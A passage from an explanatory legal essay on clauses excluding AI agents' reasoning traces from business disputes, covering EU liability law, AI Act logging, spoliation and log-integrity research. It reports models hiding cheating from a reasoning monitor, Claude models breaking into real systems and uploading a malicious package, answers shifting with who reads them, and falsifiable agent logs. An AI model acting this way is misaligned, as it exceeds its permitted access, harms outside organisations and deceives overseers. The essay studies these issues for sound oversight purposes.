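The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October, so the tenant in Hamburg could use the new rules for a sensor sold after they took effect. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

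In a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person can't enforce it directly against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this can't always give them a power to order disclosure if national legislation doesn't provide one.

Courts will also differ in how much work they can demand from companies. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, compare the Danish and Finnish drafts. Denmark's would let a court order a company to create a new document by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland's would let a court decide only how the company presents existing evidence, and would not allow fines or bailiffs to enforce the order. If an agent's records ran to thousands of pages of tool calls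 and reasoning, a Danish court could order the company to produce a chronology, while a Finnish claimant might have to compile it themselves. A Finnish defendant that withheld the records would still risk the presumption that its product was defective.

### The AI Act requires logs, but only for some systems

The Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure of existing records, while the EU's AI Act will require companies to create and keep some. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

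These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

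An agent that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person can repay a loan would normally be high-risk. An agent that sells sensors to another company would not, because the act's list of high-risk uses has no category for ordinary commercial purchasing.

Six months is short even for the systems that qualify. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, usually up to ten years after the product reached the market. A company could delete its logs after six months, and the person they concerned might not discover the harm until a year later. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose might justify keeping the logs longer, but the act leaves the provider and deployer to decide that first.

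### Do "logs" include reasoning traces?

Article 12 defines logs only as the automatic recording of events. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The act's most specific list of what to log covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. That list includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result, but not the system's reasoning.

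International standards bodies are writing a more detailed guide, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Members voted on an earlier draft (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the ballot on the final draft opened on 28 August. The final draft's abstract describes requirements and an information model for "logging of events in AI systems" but doesn't mention reasoning traces. The standard is voluntary, though companies may adopt it to show that they meet the act's requirements.

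A company that recorded its system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors could probably comply without saving the reasoning trace, although one could argue that each step of reasoning is an event and may be the first sign of a risk. Many companies can't save a readable trace because their model provider doesn't give them one, and both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control.

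The answer may be different if a high-risk system does save its trace automatically. The trace would then be an automatically generated record of how the system operated, and it would be hard to argue that the six-month minimum didn't apply. Companies that want to be free to delete traces would therefore be safer not saving them, which is unfortunate because the law is meant to ensure that records are kept.

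The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. ComplexDiscovery notes that this right became applicable on 2 August 2026, before the logging duties. A bank could explain in plain language why it refused a loan without disclosing any of the trace. The explanation may help the applicant, but the bank would write it after the decision, so it would not be an independent record of the information available to the system at the time.

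### Securities firms already keep more

American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, have much older record-keeping duties. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, they must keep copies of communications relating to their business, including internal memoranda, for at least three years. They must also keep records of each order, and they must keep some ledgers for six years. SEC staff can ask for any of these records at any time. In recent years, the agency has collected more than $1 billion in penalties from financial firms whose employees discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps without saving the messages.

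Suppose one broker's agent negotiates a bond purchase with another broker's agent. Both firms must keep the order, the confirmation and the messages between the agents, even if they signed Hoffman's clause. An employee's instruction to the agent is probably an internal communication they must also keep. The reasoning trace is harder to classify, because the model writes it without sending it to anyone. If the software forwards the trace to a supervisor or another agent for review, the trace looks more like an internal memorandum.

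FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, addressed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and suggested that firms consider how to track what agents do and decide. This guidance did not create a new duty to save reasoning traces, but a careful firm might save them anyway, since it has to supervise its agents and may need to show an examiner how it did so.

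### What the sensor supplier must keep

For an ordinary sale between companies, tax and accounting rules generally require each side to keep basic records such as the invoice and proof of payment. Both will also want to keep the signed order, since it proves their rights. They may discard the employee's prompt, the stock query and the reasoning trace until they can foresee a lawsuit, when the general duty to preserve evidence begins.

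Most purchases that companies might hand over to agents, such as machine parts, freight, office supplies, advertising and software licences, generally carry no special duty to record how the agent negotiated them. Securities firms, government contractors and some others do have such duties, and a company may have promised an insurer or auditor that it will keep more records. Otherwise, the people who can demand records despite Hoffman's clause depend on whatever the supplier chose to save. If the supplier deletes its tool logs after 30 days, the query that returned 4,000 sensors on 5 October will be gone by 4 November, eight weeks before the supplier thinks delivery is due.

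## Would the clause lead companies to keep worse records?

Few laws require the supplier to save its agent's records, so it will save them only if they are worth the trouble. Part of their value is that they might help the supplier in court, and much of their danger is that they might be used against it there. An exclusion clause reduces both the value and the danger, so people can predict that it will lead suppliers to keep either worse records or better ones.

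The clause could plausibly lead some companies to keep worse records and others to keep better ones, depending on how they treat records now. Some suppliers keep detailed records in case they have to prove that their agent behaved properly, and they would have less reason to pay for those records if courts won't look at them. A supplier that now deletes its agent's reasoning because a buyer's lawyer might read it to a jury could instead keep the reasoning and use it to improve the agent.

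### A model of the choice

Suppose a company is deciding whether to keep detailed records of its agent's sales for a year. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The records are worth b in running the business, mostly because engineers use them to find faults, and they cost c to store and protect. There is a chance q of a dispute in which they would matter. In that dispute, the company expects them to help it by G and harm it by H. It keeps the records if

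b + q(G − H) > c

If a clause keeps the records out of a share e of such disputes, the help and the harm both shrink, and the company keeps the records if

b + (1 − e) × q(G − H) > c

Two invented companies, a parts wholesaler and a freight broker, each have a one-in-ten chance of a dispute (q = 0.1), a cost of 50 and a clause that covers 80% of disputes (e = 0.8). The wholesaler's engineers rarely open the records, but its agent is careful, so the records would usually help in court. The broker's engineers use the records every day, but its agent's reasoning is full of blunt speculation about customers.

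| | Parts wholesaler | Freight broker |
|---|---|---|
| Operating value (b) | 20 | 60 |
| Help in a dispute (G) | 600 | 100 |
| Harm in a dispute (H) | 200 | 400 |
| Total without the clause | 60 | 30 |
| Total with the clause | 28 | 54 |
| Effect of the clause | Stops keeping records | Starts keeping records |

Without the clause, the wholesaler's total is 20 + 0.1 × (600 − 200) = 60, which is more than the cost of 50. The clause cuts the middle term from 40 to 8, which lowers the total to 28. The broker's middle term is negative, so when the clause shrinks it from −30 to −6, the total rises from 30 to 54.

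In both cases the clause moves the total towards b. A very broad clause would therefore lead companies to keep the records they need for their own work and drop the ones they were keeping for their lawyers.

The effect also depends on what share of a company's disputes the clause covers. The wholesaler stops keeping records once the clause covers a quarter of its disputes, but the broker starts only when it covers more than two thirds. At 50% coverage, the wholesaler has stopped but the broker hasn't started, so a moderately broad clause can do harm without doing any good. With other invented numbers, the broker would start before the wholesaler stopped.

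The model also assumes that the records are equally harmful in every dispute, which is probably wrong for Hoffman's sketch because of its fraud exception. Suppose the broker's records help it by 100 in any dispute. They harm it by 100 in ordinary arguments about wording and by 1,600 in fraud cases, which make up the 20% of disputes that the clause doesn't cover. The average harm is still 400. But the clause now removes only the disputes in which help and harm cancel out, so the broker's total stays at 30 and it still keeps no records. Version two of the sensor deal illustrates why the fraud exception is worth having, but the exception means that the clause does little to reassure a company whose main worry is fraud claims.

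The model leaves out the records' value to anyone but the company. If the wholesaler's records would be worth another 100 to other users of the same AI model, or to researchers who study how agents fail, the wholesaler still stops keeping them because it receives none of that value. The model also treats whether to keep a trace as the company's only decision. But a company also influences whether the trace is faithful, and it could keep a complete trace that it had arranged to be bland.

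### When deletion becomes spoliation

Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, whether or not doing so benefits the company. Destroying or failing to keep evidence in breach of this duty is spoliation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the consequences for electronic records in federal court.

The rule applies if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company (an "adverse inference"), or decide the whole case against it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article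 in the journal *Judicature*, several federal appeals courts had previously allowed an adverse inference for negligence. Companies therefore risk a lighter penalty for carelessness under the current rule.

Suppose the sensor supplier's routine deletion is due to remove the stock query on 4 November, and on 2 November the buyer threatens to claim for late delivery. The supplier has two days to find the log and switch off the deletion. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a briefing by the law firm Kilpatrick, quotes the leading decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), under which a company in this position must suspend its routine deletion policy. If the supplier's lawyers take a week, the log will be gone. The buyer could ask for measures to repair the damage, but would probably not get an adverse inference, because the supplier was slow rather than dishonest.

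If the buyer first complains on 10 November, the supplier has probably done nothing wrong. *The Discovery Mismatch*, a webcast report from HaystackID, which sells discovery services, describes recent cases in which courts imposed no sanctions because companies had deleted recordings under an established policy before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge on the webcast's panel, explained that those companies had policies and followed them.

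### Does an irrelevance clause narrow the duty to preserve?

The duty to preserve covers only relevant evidence, and the heading of Hoffman's clause labels agents' reasoning "Not Relevant". A supplier might therefore delete a reasoning trace after a dispute begins and argue that it had no duty to keep it.

The closest decision is the September 2025 ruling about the New York Times's internal AI tool, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The Times had lost some of the tool's logs. According to Kilpatrick, its lawyers had ordered staff to keep them, but the employee responsible thought the system stored them for a year, not 90 days. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to question the Times about its efforts to preserve evidence. The court refused to allow this. It held that the logs were irrelevant, so their accidental loss "does not implicate" Rule 37(e).

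The supplier could cite this decision, but a judge in that case had considered the claims and found the logs irrelevant. No court seems to have decided whether two companies can achieve the same result by contract before a dispute.

The supplier's argument is plausible in version one, where the buyer wants the trace only to interpret "end of quarter", but relying on it would be risky, and a careful lawyer would tell the supplier to keep everything. *Zubulake* extends the duty to preserve to material that the other side is reasonably likely to request. When the buyer first complains, the supplier can't know whether the buyer will later allege fraud or dispute its own agent's authority, and Hoffman's exceptions keep the records discoverable in both cases. People outside the contract may also want the records.

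The clause could still help a supplier that ignored this advice. To get an adverse inference, the buyer would have to prove that the supplier intended to deprive the buyer of the evidence. The supplier could reply that it deleted the trace because it honestly believed the contract had made it useless. So the clause might weaken the penalty for deletion, even though the supplier would still have the same duty to preserve the trace. A drafter could prevent this by adding a sentence that says nothing in the clause affects either side's duty to preserve evidence.

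### Google's disappearing chats

Google, for example, set up its internal chats with lawsuits in mind. In 2008, executives reminded employees that the company faced significant legal and regulatory matters, and made "off the record" the default setting for chats. Years later, one-to-one chats still disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee saved them.

Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over its app store rules. Google had a duty to preserve relevant chats by then, but it left automatic deletion on and let employees decide which messages to keep. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had fallen "strikingly short" in retaining them. Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages* reports that he criticized Google for giving each employee "carte blanche" to judge what was relevant when it could have saved every chat. Google responded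 that its teams had worked conscientiously for years.

Donato eventually told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* (Edelman) quotes him calling this a "reasonable and proportionate remedy" for an intentional failure to preserve evidence. Epic won, and the appeals court affirmed the result in an opinion by McKeown, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

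Judges in two other antitrust cases against Google also criticised its record-keeping. Leonie Brinkema described a "systematic disregard" of the rules on spoliation, and Amit Mehta thought the lost chats might warrant sanctions, but neither judge imposed any. A company that weighed only these three outcomes might conclude that deletion was worth the risk.

The Google cases support the hopeful prediction's assumption that fear of litigation makes companies keep less. Storage costs can hardly explain why Google deleted short text messages after a day. But the cases give much less reason to think that an exclusion clause would have changed Google's behaviour, because Google was worried about regulators and antitrust claims. The Justice Department had no contract with Google, and a term about interpreting Google's agreement with Epic would not have kept the chats out of an antitrust trial. In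 the model, e would have been close to zero for the disputes that mattered most to Google.

Google's opponents also accuse its staff of changing what they put in writing. A later court filing that Edelman summarises cites employees discussing which subjects to raise in which channels, and alleges that Google had a policy of wrongly labelling sensitive material "privileged and confidential" to avoid discovery. An AI agent has no career to protect, but the people who configure it might limit what it records to protect their own.

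### What lawyers and engineers recommend for AI logs

Current advice to companies about AI records reflects a similar concern. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that overly broad retention "creates burden and risk". (ESI is electronically stored information.) The law firm thinks companies may not need to keep exploratory prompts and draft outputs that don't inform a business decision. Eric Stansell, a discovery lawyer at Tyson Foods, told the HaystackID webcast that there was "more value in getting rid of data than keeping it too long".

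*Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, a blog post by an engineer named Pan, gives the most direct advice about reasoning traces. Pan describes an agent that suspects a customer of exploiting the refund policy, considers denying the claim and flagging the account, and then refers the case to a human because denial might be unfair. An engineer would be pleased with this trace because the agent considered a bad action and rejected it, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the agent's suspicion and the actions it considered while leaving out the referral.

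Pan therefore recommends that companies store the log of what an agent did separately from its raw reasoning. They should keep the log for a year or more, because it helps to prove that they took reasonable care. They should keep the raw reasoning for the shortest period they can manage, usually a few weeks, and copy out any trace they need to investigate an incident. Pan also suggests saving full traces only for errors and for a small random sample of successful requests.

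This sampling method would work badly in version two of the sensor deal. When the supplier's agent warranted 10,000 units and closed the sale, the software would have counted the request as a success. The supplier would probably have saved no trace of it, and no one would have noticed the error until the sensors failed to arrive.

Companies also face some pressure to keep more records. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), music publishers planned to have investigators testify about what they had got Anthropic's model to produce. The court ordered the publishers to hand over all the prompts and outputs from their investigation after suing, including the failed attempts, according to Cox and Dabdoub's *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (2026). A supplier that saved only its agent's most flattering traces could face the same demand, and would have to explain what happened to the rest. K&L Gates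 add that courts may be more willing to find that losing AI records harmed the other side when those records reflected decisions that the final documents don't explain.

All of this is advice, and nobody seems to have measured whether companies follow it or how they would respond to an exclusion clause. Still, it is a reason to apply the model separately to each kind of record. Logs of an agent's actions are useful for business and often helpful in court, and Hoffman's exceptions leave them available in disputes over authority and fraud. Most companies that keep these logs now would probably continue.

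Raw reasoning is more likely to resemble the freight broker's records, because the main drawback of keeping it is that it could hurt the company in court. A clause might persuade some companies to keep it longer. But engineers soon lose interest in old traces, and Pan thinks a rejected plan from eight months ago has almost no value for debugging. The jury Pan worries about might also be hearing a claim by a consumer or a regulator, which a clause between two businesses can't prevent. A reasonable guess is that Hoffman's clause would have little effect on action logs and would lead a few companies to keep traces for months instead of weeks.

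The employee's typed instruction is the record most at risk. Once the sale is over, the buyer's engineers have little use for the words "must arrive by 31 October". The words are valuable mainly as evidence of what the buyer wanted, and the waiver removes most of that value.

### Pressure to sanitise the trace

The clause might also affect what the traces contain. Hoffman observes that incentives can push reasoning out of the visible trace, and fear of lawsuits could be one of those incentives.

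An experiment at OpenAI showed how this can happen in training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues gave a model coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a second model read its reasoning. At first the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. To discourage cheating, the researchers then penalised the model whenever the second model found such a statement. After enough training, the model still cheated often but largely stopped writing about it, so the researchers lost their best means of detecting the cheating.

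A company worried about jurors might want a similar result, with reasoning that never speculates about customers or mentions a risk that the agent then ignores. The sensor supplier couldn't train a model it rents to reason this way, but it could instruct its agent to leave such remarks out. A company that runs its own model could train it to do so, as could a model provider whose business customers kept asking for traces that would look better in court. No company is known to have done this for legal reasons.

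A company can also make its records more flattering without changing the agent's reasoning. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a system that logs who approved an agent's action but not how long that person looked at it. The company could use such a log to prove that a human approved a purchase, and nobody could tell from it that the person clicked "yes" after two seconds.

For people who oversee AI systems, the best argument for the clause is that companies would have less reason to sanitise traces if courts couldn't use them. A sanitised trace could mislead everyone who reads it, including the company's own engineers. Sanitising is also harder to detect than deletion, which leaves an obvious gap. But Hoffman's clause would remove only part of the incentive to sanitise, because the most damaging passages, such as a stock figure that contradicts a warranty, could still be used to prove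 fraud.

Hoffman's exception for a party that "deliberately caused its agent to produce or conceal a record" offers some protection. If the supplier had told its agent never to mention shortages in its reasoning, the buyer could use that instruction as evidence. The exception is less useful against sanitising in training, because a buyer would find it very hard to prove why a model writes the way it does. It may also not cover an employee who shortens the deletion period, since the employee hasn't caused the agent to do anything.

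### An investigation that needed old transcripts

An investigation by Anthropic shows what overseers can learn from detailed records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed exercise. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

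Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which contain a model's reasoning along with its actions. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, it discovered a set that the search had missed. One transcript in that set recorded a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity.

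The January transcript was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. A company that deleted raw reasoning after a few weeks could still have discovered the break-in from its action logs, because the first scan looked for things like public web addresses. But the company would have had much more trouble working out why the model broke in.

The reasons differed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised this was wrong. From the actions alone, the researchers would have seen only two break-ins. The traces suggested that Opus 4.7 had misjudged what it was allowed to do, which the researchers could then test. When they replayed parts of its run with added clues that nobody had authorised the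 attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

The most serious incident also shows how misleading a trace can be. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic had been too quick in its July report to treat the model's stated beliefs as its real ones.

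Anthropic changed its view partly because of two experiments. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response the model had received from outside systems, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. In the other, researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but mostly carried on. It gave up its original route to uploading the package only when researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet.

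The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers interrupted the run to ask the model whether its actions might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was at risk.

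A supporter of exclusion could fairly cite this to show that courts should not accept the reasons stated in a trace without checking them. It is also a strong reason to keep the trace together with the instructions and tool results, because the researchers needed all of them to discover that the stated reasons were unreliable. With only a summary of the reasoning, they might have kept the July explanation.

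Anthropic had reasons to keep these transcripts that an ordinary supplier lacks. It develops the models, so old transcripts help it improve its product. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, although the affected organisations could presumably use it against Anthropic in court. A supplier whose sales agent had given 300 customers the same false stock figure might just switch to another agent and let the logs expire.

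The model provider might not be able to investigate on its own. It may have the agent's full reasoning for a time, but it wouldn't know that the warehouse held only 4,000 sensors. The supplier knows that, but usually can't read the reasoning. To find out why the agent kept overstating stock, someone would have to match the provider's traces with the supplier's sales records before either company deleted its records.

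## Can courtroom use be limited without losing the records?

Aviation regulators have also had trouble with records that disappear too soon. They require aircraft operators to record their pilots, while Congress restricts how courts can use the recordings. American law protects hospitals that report medical errors and companies that repair a hazard after someone gets hurt. These rules all keep useful evidence from a court for the sake of safety, but they differ in whether anyone must make a record and who can read it.

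### Cockpit recordings

Airliners and many business jets must carry a cockpit voice recorder. It starts when the crew powers up the aircraft, so nobody chooses which conversations to keep. Under the older American standard, it keeps the last two hours and records over the rest. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

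The change addressed a problem much like the one with the supplier's 30-day logs. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline learned how serious this was, the recorder had recorded over the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 with overwritten recordings and has reported at least 14 more since. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one.

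After an accident, the NTSB usually takes the recorder, and the FAA can get the data from it. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a recording to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence. But once the airline has the recorder back, the FAA cannot control what the airline does with it.

Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a party can't get the recording through ordinary discovery. The judge must first review it in private, and may release it only if the available transcripts would not be enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence. The section also bars the use of any part of the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages over the accident.

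The restriction still allows recordings to be used in court in important cases. In *United States v. Moussaoui*, a prosecution over the September 11 attacks, the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, let the government play the recording from Flight 93 to the jury.

It is less clear whether these limits make pilots more candid. Four people and the Teamsters union told the FAA that longer recordings might lead crews to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The agency replied that the law limits its own use of recordings and that the safety benefits outweighed the privacy concerns, but it offered no measurements of how crews talk. Pilots also have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, so recording may affect their small talk more than what they say about flying.

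### Error reports and repairs

In 1999, the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable medical errors caused as many as 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the implementing rule, HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), hospitals and doctors may send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, which analyses reports from many providers. (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.)

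Reporting to a safety organisation is voluntary. A provider that reports gets a federal privilege that generally keeps the reports and related analysis out of lawsuits, with a few exceptions, such as in some criminal cases. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical chart or other original records. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that records it, but not the hospital's report to the safety organisation about why it happened.

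The official reviews don't establish whether the privilege leads staff to report more errors. *Patient Safety Act* (2010), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said it was too early to evaluate the law. *Patient Safety Organizations*, a later study by the health department's inspector general, examined how many hospitals took part and what they gained. A more recent brief, *The PSO Program*, relies on what experts, hospitals and safety organisations told the inspector general about barriers to progress. A hospital can join the programme and value it even if its nurses report no more errors than before.

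The effect is hard to measure because a rise in reports could mean more candour or more mistakes. A convincing study would compare the reports with the errors independent reviewers found in patients' charts, before and after a hospital joined, and do the same at hospitals that didn't join. It would need a baseline like the inspector general's 2010 finding that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm from their care.

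Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits the use of later repairs as evidence of fault. Suppose the sensor supplier responds to the buyer's complaint by adding an automatic stock check to its sales agent. If the rule applies, the buyer can't use the new check to prove that the supplier was careless in October, but can use it to rebut a claim that such a check was impossible. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers contract claims. Most courts exclude only the repair and still admit evidence of the investigation that led to it.

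The rule does not require anyone to record anything or give investigators any access. Its drafters justified it partly as a way to avoid discouraging safety improvements, but cited no data on whether it works. Its effect is probably modest, because a company that leaves a known hazard in place risks a much worse lawsuit after the next accident.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners about records that organisations keep for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation thought it was an improvement, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records or falsifying them. The survey did not test whether legal protection would have prevented this.

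### What a private clause can't copy

Airlines must record their pilots, and the NTSB can obtain the recordings without anyone's consent. Hoffman's clause restricts the use of records but doesn't require anyone to keep them or give an investigator access to them. A buyer and supplier could add both terms by contract, but they can't create a privilege against third parties the way Congress did for hospitals. A supplier that kept candid traces because of the clause might still have to give them to a worker injured by a faulty sensor.

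The legal shields are also better targeted. The hospital privilege protects the analysis but leaves the original facts available, whereas Hoffman's waiver covers both the employee's typed instruction and the trace. The aviation statute requires the judge to consider whether other evidence would be enough. In version two of the sensor deal, a judge applying that test might keep the trace sealed and let the buyer prove the shortage from the stock query, unless the supplier claimed its agent had never used the query's result.

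### Narrowing the exclusion, or making suppliers earn it

The parties could redraft the clause to exclude only the reasoning trace, and only when a party offers it to interpret a term. Prompts, configurations and tool logs would remain available for every purpose. In version two, the supplier could still argue that the buyer wanted the trace to interpret "in stock", but it could not use that argument to withhold the query that returned 4,000 units. The buyer might also see the lowest price in the agent's configuration, so the parties would need a confidentiality term, and their lawyers would have more to read. The redraft would not stop the supplier from deleting the query after 30 days.

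A tougher redraft would let a party invoke the exclusion only if it had kept complete records for, say, two years. This would give the careful wholesaler in the earlier model of record-keeping a reason to keep its logs. If each sale produced 50,000 words of text, 5,000 sales would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which costs pennies a month to store. It would cost more to secure two years of employees' instructions and customers' details, and to handle requests to delete personal data.

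However, this condition has a weakness in version two. It works against a supplier that keeps only the records that favor it, but not against one that deletes both the query and the trace, because that supplier loses only the right to exclude records that no longer exist.

To deal with that supplier, the clause could require the tribunal to presume that a party's agent received the correct information if the party can't produce a listed record. The buyer in version two could show from the date codes on the sensors that the warranty was false, and the supplier would then have to prove that its agent had not seen the true figure. A backup showing that the database wrongly listed 10,000 units would be enough. Unlike the adverse inference under the federal rules, this presumption would not require proof that the supplier deleted anything on purpose.

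The presumption could be harsh on an honest supplier. If its warranty was an innocent mistake and a server failure destroyed the proof, the tribunal might still find fraud, and the supplier would then owe $900,000 instead of the capped $40,000. A fairer version would presume only what information the agent had and leave the buyer to prove the other elements of fraud, or would raise the cap to a fixed amount. A judge might also resist a contract term that prescribes what to infer from missing evidence, though an arbitrator would probably be more willing to apply it.

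A penalty for gaps also gives a dishonest supplier a reason to fill them with false entries. In Brandes's tests, automatic checks of a decision record's format and consistency could not detect whether it was false.

### A log with only one writer

Both the condition and the presumption depend on knowing whether a supplier's records are complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that nobody can establish this from a log that only the supplier writes.

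Suppose the supplier produces a log with one stock query, which returned 10,000 units. The agent may have made only that query, or it may have made an earlier one that returned 4,000, and the supplier left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result in both. A check that certified the log as complete would be wrong in the second case. A reliable check can therefore report, at most, that it cannot determine whether the log is complete.

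Digital signatures and hash chains don't solve this. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone with a trusted copy of an earlier fingerprint can detect a later change. But if the supplier never writes an entry, the chain shows no break. The proof assumes, in the supplier's favor, that the supplier may omit events but never invents them.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on real agent software. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, the software that ran the agent was the only writer of the agent's record. They then made one program falsify its records in 28 runs, by leaving out a model reply or adding a sentence the model never wrote, and the records passed the hash-chain check every time. People who read a separate set of records, half of them altered, noticed only 37% of the alterations.

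Records can also be incomplete by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used program SWE-agent dropped tool calls that the model had made, without any interference from the researchers.

Both papers propose having someone outside the supplier's control keep a separate record of the same events. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of what passed between the software, the model and the outside world. In their strictest test, comparing the ledger with the software's own record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

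In many sales, parties other than the supplier already receive part of the record. The buyer has the agents' messages, and the model provider receives the result of the stock query. In the Dai experiment, the provider's stored copies matched the researchers' ledger exactly. A redrafted clause could therefore name the provider as a second record-keeper and require the supplier to authorise the release of the provider's copy. That copy would prove what the agent received and wrote, but not that the written reasoning reflected how the agent reached its decision.

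### Deposit with a neutral party

The buyer and supplier could also pay an independent company to hold the records. If the supplier sent its records there on 5 October, the company would still have the stock query after the supplier's copy was deleted on 4 November. In a dispute, an expert could open the file and answer an agreed question, such as what stock figure the supplier's agent had received before it signed. In version two, the expert would answer 4,000, and the buyer would not need to see the supplier's lowest price.

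Some arbitration rules already provide for this kind of inspection. Goodwin (2026) describes the AI rules of JAMS, an arbitration provider. Those rules have preset confidentiality levels for technical material, and qualified experts examine AI systems in a secure environment. The parties have to choose arbitration in advance, and the inspection helps only if the records still exist.

An expert charging $500 an hour for 20 hours would cost $10,000, or 2.5% of the sensor order. That seems reasonable in a dispute over $900,000, but not in one over a few late boxes. The deposit company would also hold the negotiating limits of many competing businesses, so a security breach there could be worse than one at any single business. Other people could also subpoena the deposit company.

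A deposit protects only what the supplier sends. If the supplier leaves out the query that returned 4,000, the neutral company will preserve an incomplete file. To prevent this, the neutral company would have to receive the agent's queries and messages directly and in real time, which would cost more and expose more of the supplier's business. Because many suppliers can't read their own agents' traces, the neutral company would also need the model provider's cooperation to get more than a summary.

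### Access for people outside the dispute

Besides permitting disclosure to regulators, a redrafted clause could let either side share records with auditors and the agent's developer to investigate a fault, while still excluding the records from the parties' own dispute. In version two, sharing the records would not directly help the buyer recover its loss, but it might help the developer discover that the same agent had overstated stock to other customers.

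The main risk is to privacy, since prompts and traces can contain employees' names and customers' confidential details. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For an overstated warranty, these might be the stock query, its result, the quantity in the order and the times. An investigator who wanted to know why the agent kept overstating stock would need more, probably including the trace.

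### Checking actions before they happen

The parties would argue less about traces if the software had stopped the false warranty. Before the supplier's agent warranted 10,000 units, another program could have checked that number against the stock database and blocked the agent from signing if stock was too low.

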